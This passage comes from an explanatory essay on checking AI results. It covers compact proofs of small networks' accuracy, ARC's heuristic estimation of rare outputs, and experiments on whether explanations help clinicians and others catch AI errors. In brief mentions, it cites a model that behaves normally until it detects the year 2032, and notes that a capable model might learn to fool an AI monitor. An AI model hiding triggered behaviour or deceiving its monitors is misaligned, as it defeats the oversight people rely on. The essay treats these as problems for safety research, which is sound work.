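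A risk score used in sentencing is harder still to check, because the decision can remove the evidence. If a judge keeps a man in prison because of a high score, nobody can find out whether he would have committed another crime that year if he had been free. If she releases him, a later arrest or its absence is some evidence, but it comes only after the decision, and an arrest is not the same as a crime. A program could confirm that the score follows from his file, as it could for the X-ray's 0.93, but that would not show that he is dangerous.

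## Turn an explanation into a guarantee about the system

Even when nobody can check each result, people may be able to prove how often the whole system is right. A proof based on an understanding of how the system works would come close to what the ISO/IEC committee wanted in 2020, because nobody would have to infer the system's accuracy from past results. Researchers have produced such proofs for a few very small neural networks.

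Researchers use mechanistic interpretability to work out, from a trained network's parameters, what algorithm the network has learned. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes the aim as reverse-engineering networks into components that people can understand. Researchers look for circuits, the parts of a network that together produce a particular behaviour, and often test their account by removing a part and running the network again. The study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 is an example of mechanistic interpretability. Unlike a heat map, a mechanistic explanation gives the steps from the input to the result.

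### The largest of four numbers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 networks, each from a different random starting point, to pick out the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Given 12, 50, 7 and 31, for example, a network should answer 50. The networks were transformers, the type behind current language models, but they had only one layer and about 8,000 parameters. On average, they were right on 99.92% of inputs.

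This figure is exact, because there are only 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs and a computer can try them all. Gross and colleagues count this check as a proof. It takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) arithmetic operations and requires no understanding of the network. But each additional number in the input multiplies the possible inputs by 64, so ten numbers would give more than a billion billion.

By examining the parameters, the researchers found that the networks work in two steps:

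1. The network gives each of the four numbers a share of its "attention", which determines how strongly that number affects the output. If a number is larger by 1, it gets about 3.4 times as much attention.
2. The network copies the numbers it attends to, so that each possible answer gets a score that depends on its share of attention. The answer with the highest score wins.

If the input is 10, 12, 30 and 31, then 31 gets about 77% of the attention, 30 gets about 23%, and the other two get almost none. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Removing the part of the attention that depends on position changed accuracy by no more than about a hundredth of a percentage point.

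### From the mechanism to a proof

To turn this account into a guarantee, Gross and colleagues wrote programs that read a network's parameters and calculate a number C. They then proved that, for every network of this design,

C(parameters) ≤ true accuracy

Running the program on a particular network therefore gives a lower bound on that network's accuracy. The researchers measure the proof's length by the number of operations the program needs.

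One program relies on how attention mixes the numbers. Take the input 20, 35, 50, 41. Suppose the network is right on every input that has 50 as its largest number, 41 in last place, and at most one other value, either 20 or 35. Then it must also be right on the original input, because a mixture of 20 and 35 can't do more harm than the worse of the two alone. So the program only needs to check inputs with at most three different values, and it assumes the worst possible order for each. If it can't settle an input this way, it counts the network's answer as wrong.

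This takes about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer than trying every input, and proves an accuracy of 95.31% on average. Shorter proofs, which consider only two of the numbers at a time, prove less:

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Examine inputs with at most three different values | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Consider two numbers at a time | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
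| The same, without allowing for how the parts vary together | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The last two rows differ because worst cases found separately may be impossible together. Suppose two quantities depend on the same number y. They are 10 and 1 if y is 1, and 2 and 9 if y is 2. Their sum is always 11, but adding their separate minimums gives 2 + 1 = 3, which combines two values of y that can't occur together. The researchers reduced this error by moving the part of the second quantity that depends on y into the first. In this example, that would give exactly 11.

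Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. In general, shorter proofs required more understanding of the mechanism and gave looser bounds. Among proofs of the same length, bounds tended to be tighter for networks that matched the explanation more closely, although the clearest of these trends accounted for only about 40% of the variation.

This gives researchers a better test of faithfulness than deleting pixels does. The program allows for the largest possible difference between the simplified explanation and the real network, so the bound holds even if the explanation is false, though it may then be useless. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to grade mechanistic explanations for both accuracy and simplicity.

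### Errors without a pattern

An explanation of a network's mechanism is never complete, and the effects it leaves out look like noise. Suppose it omits 1,000 small effects, each of which could shift a score up or down by 0.01. If the effects are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the total shift is typically about 0.3. But a proof has to allow for the possibility that they all shift the score in the same direction, for a total of 10.

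Gross and colleagues had this problem when they separately simplified each of the matrices that determine attention. Their bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made their bound on accuracy useless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't accumulate. If so, the problem will get worse in networks with more layers.

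Even for this small task, ordinary testing gives a more precise figure than the short proofs. With 10,000 random inputs, a tester could estimate the accuracy to within about a tenth of a percentage point. Unlike a proof, that estimate could be wrong because of an unlucky sample, but few people would prefer a guaranteed 70% to a nearly certain 99.9%. The argument for compact proofs is that they might one day cover failures too rare for any test to find.

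### Clock arithmetic

In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues studied a harder type of network, which adds numbers on a clock with 59 hours. On this clock, 40 + 30 is 11, because 70 is 11 more than 59. Earlier researchers had found that such networks turn the numbers into angles, but had treated the middle layer of 512 neurons as a black box.

Yip and colleagues discovered that this layer estimates the area under a curve by adding up rectangles, as students do when they learn numerical integration. Each neuron contributes one rectangle, and together they approximate

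∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

where φ runs from −π to π. Here a and b are the numbers to add, c is a possible answer, k is a multiple of 2π/59, and ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum, because the cosine is then 1. The network does this for several values of k and picks the answer with the highest total.

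In the network they studied most closely, Yip and colleagues proved that the rectangles miss the true area by at most 48% to 70%, depending on k. They did this without running the layer on all 3,481 pairs of numbers. When they ran it on all of them, the error was 3% to 5%. They attribute the gap to their incomplete understanding of how errors in neighbouring rectangles cancel. The bound also covers only this one layer, so it doesn't show how often the network's answers are right. The explanation doesn't fit every network, either. Of the 151 they trained, 100 had the expected match between input and output frequencies in every neuron.

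Compact proofs can reveal such misfits. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) reports on 100 networks that learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. A proof based on one explanation gave a lower bound on accuracy near 100% for about half of them and 0% for the rest. A bound of 0% means that the explanation couldn't support a guarantee, not that the network is always wrong. Many of the networks with a 0% bound departed from the explanation in specific ways. A rival explanation gave no useful bound for any of the 100.

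### Heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organisation that funded the study of the four numbers, has chosen to give up certainty. Its paper *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) proposed heuristic arguments as a third option besides interpretability and formal proof. A heuristic argument gives a best estimate, which a later argument may overturn. It treats quantities as unrelated until somebody points out a connection, so it would put the total of the 1,000 small effects at around 0.3 instead of 10.

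The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the advantage with a disaster that happens only if three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If they are independent, the probability of disaster is 10⁻¹⁸. Analysts could estimate the three separate probabilities with about three million samples, while they would need about 10¹⁸ to expect to see the disaster itself. But the 10⁻¹⁸ figure is correct only if the conditions are independent. If they share a cause and always occur together, the probability is 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher.

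For a whole network, the default is to assume that its parameters are random. According to *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), an estimator given no arguments should predict that a trained network does as badly as an untrained one. Each argument that explains some of the network's structure should bring the estimate closer to the truth.

The organisation calls an estimate mechanistic if it comes from the structure of the network rather than from the assumption that untested inputs will resemble the tested ones. Suppose a network takes in 20 bits, so there are 1,048,576 possible inputs, and the default estimate of its average output is 0. Somebody tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A statistician would estimate an average close to 1. A mechanistic estimator would give 100/1,048,576, or about 0.0001, because it has no reason to expect the other inputs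 to behave the same way. That is far too low if the network always outputs 1, but then there should be an explanation of why it does, and an estimator given that explanation can answer correctly. Requiring mechanistic estimates is a strict version of the committee's demand to go beyond the inductive observation that a system seems to work.

The researchers' goal is to do at least as well as random sampling with the same amount of computation. Sampling 1/ε² inputs gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. In its simplest form, their "matching sampling principle" holds that, for every network M, there is a short explanation π with which an estimator G can achieve

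(G(M, π) − average output)² ≤ ε² · variance of the output

in about the same time. Since π could simply state the average, the full version requires the estimator to answer many randomly chosen questions about the network. They believe the principle but haven't proved it. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, call a closely related conjecture bold. It would imply, for example, that people could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play a single game.

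The organisation wants these explanations to be used by an algorithm, not read by people. It expects that an explanation may be as long as the network itself and just as hard to read. A hospital might then get a good estimate of its system's error rate, but nobody there would understand the reasons for it. This would satisfy only half of the committee's aim, because the committee also wanted explanations to communicate understanding.

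### Beating random sampling

Wu and colleagues have reached the goal for one class of networks, untrained wide ones with random parameters. For example, suppose a single neuron's input z follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its output is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Averaging 100 random outputs would give about 0.40, with a typical error of 0.06. But the exact average, 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399, can be calculated from a formula without any samples.

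For a whole network, they apply formulas like this one layer at a time:

1. Start with the averages, spreads and correlations of the inputs, which they specify in advance.
2. Use the parameters to calculate the same quantities for the neurons in the next layer.
3. Adjust them for the neurons' outputs being cut off at zero.
4. Repeat until the last layer, where the average is the estimate.

For more precision, they also track how three or four neurons vary together. They proved that, for networks of a fixed depth, their best method needs fewer operations than sampling, by a factor proportional to the width (the number of neurons per layer). The proof covers neurons whose outputs are polynomials and requires fairly high precision.

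The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* tested its methods on networks of width 256 with neurons like the one above. With two hidden layers (the layers between input and output), the best methods beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 for the same number of operations. With four, the factor was between 10 and 100. With eight, the methods began to do worse than sampling at the highest precision tested. The paper adds that the methods often take longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously optimised the code.

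### Rare outputs

The gains were largest for events too rare to show up in a sample, which is where testing is weakest. Such events can also become much more likely after the tests. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

Wu and colleagues estimated how often one output of a random network would exceed a high threshold. They allowed their method about as many operations as it takes to run 5,695 samples. That many samples would usually include no case of an event with a probability of 1 in 570,000, but their method estimated probabilities that low with a relative error of under 30%.

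The results for trained networks are less encouraging. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested methods for estimating how often a small language model would choose a particular next word or piece of a word. The models had one, two or four layers, and the input was random text of eight kinds, such as strings of English words or computer code. Wu and Hilton ran about four billion samples to find the true probabilities, which lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times.

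They compared two approaches:

- *Importance sampling* searches for inputs that make the rare output more likely, then corrects for having chosen them. Suppose the output occurs only after a word that appears in one in a million texts. Researchers could put the word into half of their test texts and count each of those as 0.000002 of a text. If the output follows in 30% of the texts with the word, the estimate is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.000002, or 3 in 10 million.
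- *Activation extrapolation* fits a distribution to the model's internal values. The better of the two versions splits the values into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. Any first part can then go with any second part, so 65,536 samples yield about four billion artificial ones.

On trained language models, both approaches beat ordinary sampling, but looking for bad inputs (importance sampling) worked better than reasoning from a presumption of independence (activation extrapolation). Wu and Hilton still consider the second approach promising, because a search can be hopeless. For example, nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output of a cryptographic hash function, but it is easy to estimate how often that output occurs by treating the function as random.

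*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) criticises both approaches. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often finds no suitable input and returns an estimate of zero, which is the most dangerous error. Activation extrapolation tends to overestimate rare events because uncorrelated values can still be dependent, and because language models produce extreme internal values more often than the method assumes. The paper proposes splitting a rare event into stages, so a one-in-a-billion event could become nine stages that each have a one-in-ten probability.

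### Why training makes it harder

Training gives a network the structure that makes it useful, but the estimates for random networks ignore that structure. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center want a program to monitor the training, record each new piece of structure as it forms, and pass it to the estimator as advice. They think the finished parameters may not be enough, because most cryptographers believe that someone can scramble a program so that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's parameters were scrambled like that, analysing them after training would be hopeless.

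Nobody has yet shown that the plan works. In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one of the researchers admits that they don't fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure and using it in an estimate, and says that continued failure would be a serious warning sign. The organisation is running a contest to improve its methods for random networks, with prizes of at least $100,000, according to its *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. AIcrowd, its partner in the contest, calls doing the same for trained networks "remarkably hard".

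### What people still have to supply

Any accuracy figure depends on which inputs people use. Gross and colleagues treated all 16,777,216 inputs as equally likely. Their networks copy numbers below about 7 less reliably than larger ones, but only one input in 7,000 consists entirely of such numbers, so this barely affects the average. Someone who used a network only to compare small numbers might get many wrong answers, even though the proof of its overall accuracy was correct.

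The researchers could repeat the proof for a different mix of inputs, but somebody would have to specify the mix, and nobody can write down the distribution of next year's chest X-rays. The Alignment Research Center's researchers would estimate such distributions from samples, arguing that nothing has shaped patients to look good to testers the way training may have shaped a model. It is sensible to treat patients and models differently, but the hospital would still have to assume that future patients will resemble past ones.

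People also have to define a right answer, which for X-rays could only be a set of labels or some other formal rule. To estimate the chance of a disaster, the organisation imagines using a second AI system to recognise disastrous outputs, but concedes that a more capable model might learn to fool it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) conclude that only evidence from outside the model can establish what its mechanisms reveal about the world, as Oh and Jin concluded about post-hoc explanations.

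A bound on average accuracy also can't replace a certificate, because it doesn't show which results are right.

### The largest networks so far

The largest trained networks in these proof studies do clock arithmetic and have about 200,000 parameters, and the proof covers only one of their layers. The estimates that beat sampling were clearly better on random networks with about 330,000 parameters. The contest uses deeper random networks. *A technique census of Phase 1* gives their width as 256 and their depth as 32, which makes about two million parameters. Commercial language models have billions of parameters.

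*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) judged that proving interesting properties of large, general AI systems was well beyond what the field could do. Researchers have since looked for ways to build proofs from tools that already work on larger models. One such tool is the crosscoder, which breaks down a network's internal values into simpler features across several layers. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how to construct a compact proof from these features, but only in principle. One obstacle is that several features can affect the same neuron, which causes errors that the proof has to allow for.

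## Test whether the explanation helps people catch errors

An explanation is evidence for a result only if it tends to look different when the result is wrong. Only half of the scans that the X-ray system flags show disease. Suppose a doctor finds the explanation sensible for 95% of the correct flags and 80% of the wrong ones. Among 200 flags, 100 correct and 100 wrong, she would see 95 + 80 = 175 sensible explanations. A sensible explanation would therefore raise the probability that a flag is correct from 50% to 95/175, or about 54%.

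Now take a check that 90% of right flags pass but only 10% of wrong ones do. Of the 100 flags that pass, 90 are right, so passing raises the probability to 90%. Both calculations follow the same rule:

odds after = odds before × (share of right results that pass) / (share of wrong results that pass)

The ratio is about 1.2 for the explanation and 9 for the check. If an explanation looked sensible for 99% of right flags and 99% of wrong ones, the ratio would be 1, and the explanation would give no evidence that a flag was right, however convincing it was. Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026) warn in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* that an explanation can be persuasive and still give little evidence that a prediction is dependable.

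A doctor can learn more from a strange explanation than from a sensible one. In the first example, strange explanations come with 5 right flags and 20 wrong ones, so a strange explanation lowers the probability of disease to 20%. The other 80 wrong flags come with sensible explanations, so she would miss those errors if she relied on the explanation alone.

To get these percentages, researchers have to show people right and wrong results, with and without explanations, and count how many of each kind they accept. Tests of faithfulness can't provide the percentages because they compare the explanation with the model.

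### What explanations add on average

Adding an explanation to AI advice makes people slightly more accurate on average. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies of people making decisions that were either right or wrong. AI advice with explanations improved their accuracy by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no help. The improvement over AI advice alone was 0.09 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.16. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, 0.09 amounts to less than one extra right decision in 100.

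Even that may be too high. Haag rated how easily the design or reporting of each study could have biased its results. The improvement was 0.28 in the studies with a high risk of bias and 0.05 in those with a low risk, and the second figure is compatible with no effect. The kind of explanation made no significant difference. The improvement was 0.11 with feature attributions, 0.07 with similar examples, and −0.02 with counterfactuals, which describe how the input would have to change to give another result.

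Some recent medical trials found similarly modest gains. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on diseased and healthy cases) of 79.9% with AI advice alone and 82.7% when explanations were added. Explanations made 34 of them more accurate and 20 less accurate. A review of medical imaging, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with AI advice and 88.5% with both advice and a heat map, but the gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant.

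Averages like these can't distinguish between people catching more errors and people following a good system more often. They also compare people who have explanations with people who don't, so they don't show whether a person and an AI together do better than the AI alone. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) compared such teams with the better of their two members working alone, using 74 studies that other researchers had collected. When people saw explanations but never learned the right answers, the team did worse than its better member by 0.31 standard deviations. When people also learned the right answer after each case, the team did better by 0.30, though the interval for that figure runs from −0.18 to 0.48.

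Feedback may help because people who never find out which results were wrong can't learn which explanations tend to come with wrong results. But only 10 of the 74 studies gave anyone such feedback, and none randomized who received it, so something else about those 10 studies could explain the difference. Berger and colleagues therefore call for experiments that assign feedback at random.

### Clinicians with biased advice

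Researchers can only test whether explanations protect people from a bad model by giving them one. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and laboratory results, and judged how likely each was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

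The clinicians first diagnosed two patients without AI and got 73.0% of the diagnoses right. They then diagnosed six more with AI advice, which came from an ordinary model for three patients and from a deliberately biased model for the other three. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps.

| Source of the advice | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change in accuracy with heat maps |
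|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps reduced the harm from the biased advice by 2.3 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may not have helped. Even an improvement of 7.2 points would have made up for less than two thirds of the harm.

The maps did look different when the model was biased. One biased model gave anyone aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia, and the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the model's maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. Pneumonia is a disease of the lungs, so an attentive clinician had good reason to disregard the advice, yet some still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. Jabbour thinks clinicians have to understand both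 the explanation and what it is communicating. A developer may recognise at once that a map highlighting the collarbone indicates a problem, but the percentages in the calculation have to come from the people who will use the system.

### Factory workers and radiologists

Heat maps helped much more in two experiments reported in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). In the first, 48 workers at a Siemens factory inspected 200 pictures of circuit boards for defects such as missing components. In the second, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Everyone got an AI score from 0 to 100 for each picture, and a randomly chosen group also got a heat map.

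The heat maps raised balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3% among the factory workers and from 79.1% to 83.8% among the radiologists. These look like two versions of the same success until we separate the AI's right results from its wrong ones:

| | Right results accepted | Wrong results accepted | Chance that an accepted result is right, starting from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers, score only | 93.5% | 13.6% | 87% |
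| Factory workers, score and heat map | 98.6% | 3.1% | 97% |
| Radiologists, score only | 72.4% | 42.3% | 63% |
| Radiologists, score and heat map | 82.1% | 49.2% | 63% |

With heat maps, the factory workers accepted more right results and fewer wrong ones. The radiologists accepted more right results but also more wrong ones, so their acceptance was no better evidence that a result was right than it was without heat maps. Senoner and colleagues write that experts with heat maps were more likely to overrule wrong predictions, but their data support this only for the factory workers.

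The radiologists became more accurate overall because the AI was usually right. Its reported detection rates imply that it was wrong on only 5 of the 50 X-rays. In 1,000 X-rays at the same error rate, the heat maps would lead a radiologist to accept about 87 more right results and 7 more wrong ones. That could do far more good than harm if the wrong results only cause unnecessary scans, but more harm than good if they lead radiologists to miss tumours. In this trial, radiologists in both groups found 90.4% of the X-rays with lesions, so the maps didn't make them miss more disease.

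The rise from 42.3% to 49.2% may also reflect chance or those particular X-rays, because it is based on only five wrong results. The factory figures are also based on about five wrong results, although that difference was larger and statistically significant.

### Explanations in fluent language

A language model can write a fluent explanation for almost any answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied how such explanations affect readers' confidence in the answers. They had GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answer multiple-choice questions and GPT-4o answer trivia questions, then had each model explain its answers. They asked 301 people to read explanations and estimate the probability that the answers were right.

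People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the models' default explanations. Longer explanations made readers even more confident, although each model had chosen its answer before writing the explanation.

But Steyvers and colleagues also found a way to improve the explanations. A model computes a probability for each answer it gives, and this is higher, on average, for right answers. The researchers prompted the models to open with hesitant wording when this probability was low and confident wording when it was high. People's estimates then came closer to the models' true accuracy, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is what we would expect from the calculation at the start, since the wording now differed between answers that were likely to be right and answers that weren't.

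People who feel more confident don't necessarily understand the model better. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. With the model's explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged whether claims were true using explanations, retrieved passages or both. When they were wrong, their average confidence was still above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

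*Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people tend to believe plausible explanations without checking whether they are accurate or logical. It proposes showing supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low, to counteract unreasonable distrust without encouraging people who already trust the system too much.

Explanations in words don't always have this effect. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured how often people either accepted right advice or overrode wrong advice. Explanations raised this rate by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave a single combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each type of input. There was no measurable drop in how often people overrode wrong advice. This outcome was better than the radiologists', though the gains were small.

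### When people can verify the answer

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves a decision to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. For a single decision, it matters little whether the explanation describes the model's reasoning.

Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. If an AI's answer is only that there is a way through, the user has to solve the maze to check it. If the AI also draws the path, the user can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. The path is a certificate, as they point out, though a path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that there is no other way through.

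The same type of explanation, such as highlighted text, can help people catch errors in one task but not in another. If an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace, the reader can check the answer in seconds. If it calls a film review positive and highlights "the special effects wowed me", the highlight looks reasonable, but the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. The reader has to read the whole review to find out, so the highlight doesn't save any work.

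Fok and Weld sorted 29 experimental tasks from published papers by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's recommendation. It did in five tasks, and in all five the team of human and AI did better than either alone. The team did better in only three of the other 24, and in those three, so did teams that saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were published, and they say that verifiability comes in degrees. Unless researchers measure beforehand how hard an explanation is to check, they can easily decide after the experiment that a helpful explanation must have been verifiable.

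An experiment that varies the cost of checking is therefore a better test. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, designed one around mazes with four possible exits, only one of which was the true exit. The AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people were by themselves. The researchers varied three things:

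- The mazes measured 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. In a small maze, an explanation saves little effort, because people can easily find the exit themselves.
- The explanation was either a highlighted path or a list of directions such as "left, up, right". The directions contain the same path but take more effort to follow.
- The reward for a right answer could be larger or smaller. People should check more carefully when there is more to gain.

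Vasconcelos and colleagues measured overreliance, the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted. They theorized that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, so they predicted that explanations would reduce overreliance most in hard mazes and when the explanation was easy to follow. Fok and Weld count the experiment as one of five successes.

The mazes were also unusually favourable to explanations. Whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who followed the path could catch the error. In terms of the calculation, a careful check would pass all the right results and none of the wrong ones. A heat map of a lung rarely separates right results from wrong ones nearly as well.

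The theory fits the two heat map experiments well. The factory workers had a picture of a faultless board next to the one they were inspecting. When the map marked a suspicious spot, they could compare the two pictures and see whether a component was missing. This took little expertise, and people recruited online gained almost as much from the maps as the workers did (6.3 points of balanced accuracy, compared with 7.7). A radiologist who checks the marked spot still has to decide whether a faint shadow is a lesion, which is the difficult part of the job.

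The trial with biased advice also fits this argument, but it exposes a weakness in it. Doctors couldn't use the maps to verify the diagnosis, but the maps could have shown them that the model reached it for a bad reason. Fok and Weld allow for this but expect it to be rare, because a model can make a wrong decision for a plausible reason. A doctor who rejects a bad reason also still has to make the diagnosis herself.

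In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, people without medical training interpreted radiology reports. In some cases, they switched to the right answer after seeing the AI's explanation, even though their first answer and the AI's prediction were both wrong. This result fits the theory less neatly, because an explanation can't verify a wrong prediction. The explanation may have helped them refute the prediction, but they still had to find the right answer themselves. The researchers think the explanation led people to reflect on their own judgement.

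If Berger and colleagues are right, people can learn from feedback which explanations to distrust, even when no single explanation lets them verify an answer. For example, a doctor might notice over several months that most flags with a bright patch near the edge of the film turn out to be false, and start treating such patches as a warning sign. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help people understand a system's abilities over time, but their theory is about isolated decisions.

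### The dispute over post-hoc explanations in medicine

In 2021, two groups of researchers warned doctors not to expect much from post-hoc explanations. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) summarises both groups' arguments and then replies to them. Babic and colleagues called such explanations "fool's gold" because they rationalise what a black box did and give only the appearance of understanding. Ghassemi and colleagues objected that explaining how a model reached its output doesn't show that the doctor should accept the output as true. Both groups stressed that post-hoc explanations only approximate the model's reasoning.

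Critics can also point to experiments. Hatherley and colleagues mention one in which "placebic" explanations, which contain no real information about the recommendation, produced about as much trust as genuine ones. In another, explanations sometimes increased automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for information oneself. In a third, some teams did worse with explanations than without them.

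Hatherley and colleagues reply that explanations don't have to reproduce the model's reasoning to be useful. We rely on human experts' explanations even though experts often can't say how they really reached a judgement. Post-hoc explanations can help people predict how a model's output will change when the input does. Doctors can also justify a decision by combining these explanations with facts about who built the system, how it was tested and where it tends to fail. Human explanations have the same problems with bias and overconfidence.

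They are right that a useful explanation needn't match the model's reasoning. The printed line about the opacity in the lung could support a diagnosis even if the model never used the opacity. The biased model's maps correctly pointed to bone, but they helped the clinicians little, if at all. So for catching errors in single results, the critics' complaint about approximation matters less than Ghassemi and colleagues' point that an explanation of an output isn't a reason to accept it.

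The defence is weaker on whether explanations help doctors catch errors. Hatherley and colleagues rely on the radiologists' gain of 4.7 points, which is good evidence that heat maps can make doctors more accurate. But they also quote a general claim that experts with heat maps were more likely to overrule wrong predictions, when the radiologists with heat maps in that experiment overruled fewer. Their other example of reduced overreliance is the maze study, which didn't involve doctors or diagnoses.

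The comparison with human experts also leaves out how doctors come to trust each other. A doctor who has worked with a radiologist for ten years has found out many times whether the radiologist was right, and can ask her to look again. In most experiments on AI explanations, participants attend one session and never learn the right answers.

The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Hatherley and colleagues accept that post-hoc explanations are not a complete solution and may not reliably reveal shortcuts. They recommend careful training, monitoring after deployment, and "cognitive forcing", or making people think before they accept advice. For example, the software could wait 30 seconds before showing the result, or require the doctor to enter her own diagnosis first. Fok and Weld note that such measures take time and effort. On present evidence, a hospital could reasonably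 use heat maps to help doctors accept good advice they would otherwise ignore, but it should not rely on the maps to protect against a bad model.

### How to run the test before deployment

A hospital can measure what an explanation does for its own doctors. The test needs archived cases with trustworthy diagnoses, for example from a biopsy or the later course of the disease. It could go as follows:

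1. Run the system on the archived cases and sort the results into right and wrong.
2. Choose cases of both kinds. The wrong ones should include missed disease as well as false alarms, and some errors from any shortcut that people already suspect, such as the metal marker.
3. Divide the doctors at random into a group that sees only the result and a group that also sees the explanation.
4. Have them decide under ordinary conditions, with the usual screen and the usual amount of time.
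5. Calculate the share of right results and the share of wrong results that each group accepts.

It is easy to neglect testing how people respond to incorrect advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* describes a study in which all the advice was correct. The researchers acknowledge this as a limitation, since people may react differently to incorrect advice. Such a study can show that explanations make people more willing to accept good advice, but it can't show whether they also make people more willing to accept bad advice.

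The number of wrong results limits what the test can detect. Suppose each group has 20 doctors, and each doctor judges 20 wrong results, which gives 400 judgements per group. If both groups accept the wrong result in around half of their judgements, the margin of error for the difference between them is about 7 percentage points. The true margin is wider, because judgements by the same doctor or about the same X-ray are not independent. A test this small could therefore detect a fall in the acceptance rate from 50% to 30%, but not from 50% to 47%.

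Doctors who see many wrong results in the test may become more suspicious than they would be at work. Senoner and colleagues suggest that an earlier study found a smaller benefit from explanations partly because its participants also saw biased AI, which may have reduced their trust. The hospital can adjust for the extra errors by weighting the two acceptance rates according to how often the system is really wrong, but this doesn't correct for any change in the doctors' behaviour. It could run a second, longer session with a realistic number of errors to see whether the rates stay the same.

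The hospital could also give some doctors practice cases, showing them the right answer after each one, and then test them on new cases without feedback. If they catch more errors than doctors who practiced on the same cases without seeing the answers, the hospital should include this training when it introduces the system.

The test evaluates the explanation, so its results shouldn't be used to grade individual doctors. Fok and Weld give the example of a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If that person is unsure and follows the AI, the choice is sensible even when the AI is wrong. Asking doctors whether the explanations helped can't replace counting the errors they catch, because explanations can raise confidence much more than accuracy.

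A third group could get a placebo, such as a heat map from a different patient's X-ray. If these doctors accept as many results as the doctors who see the real maps, the content of the maps isn't what persuades them.

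## Judge whether the decision is reasonable

Suppose a lender buys an applicant's medical records from a data broker, and its model correctly predicts from her serious illness that she won't repay a loan. The law may still forbid the lender from refusing her on that basis. Analysts could discover by examining the model that it used the records, but they would have to read the law to find out whether this was allowed.

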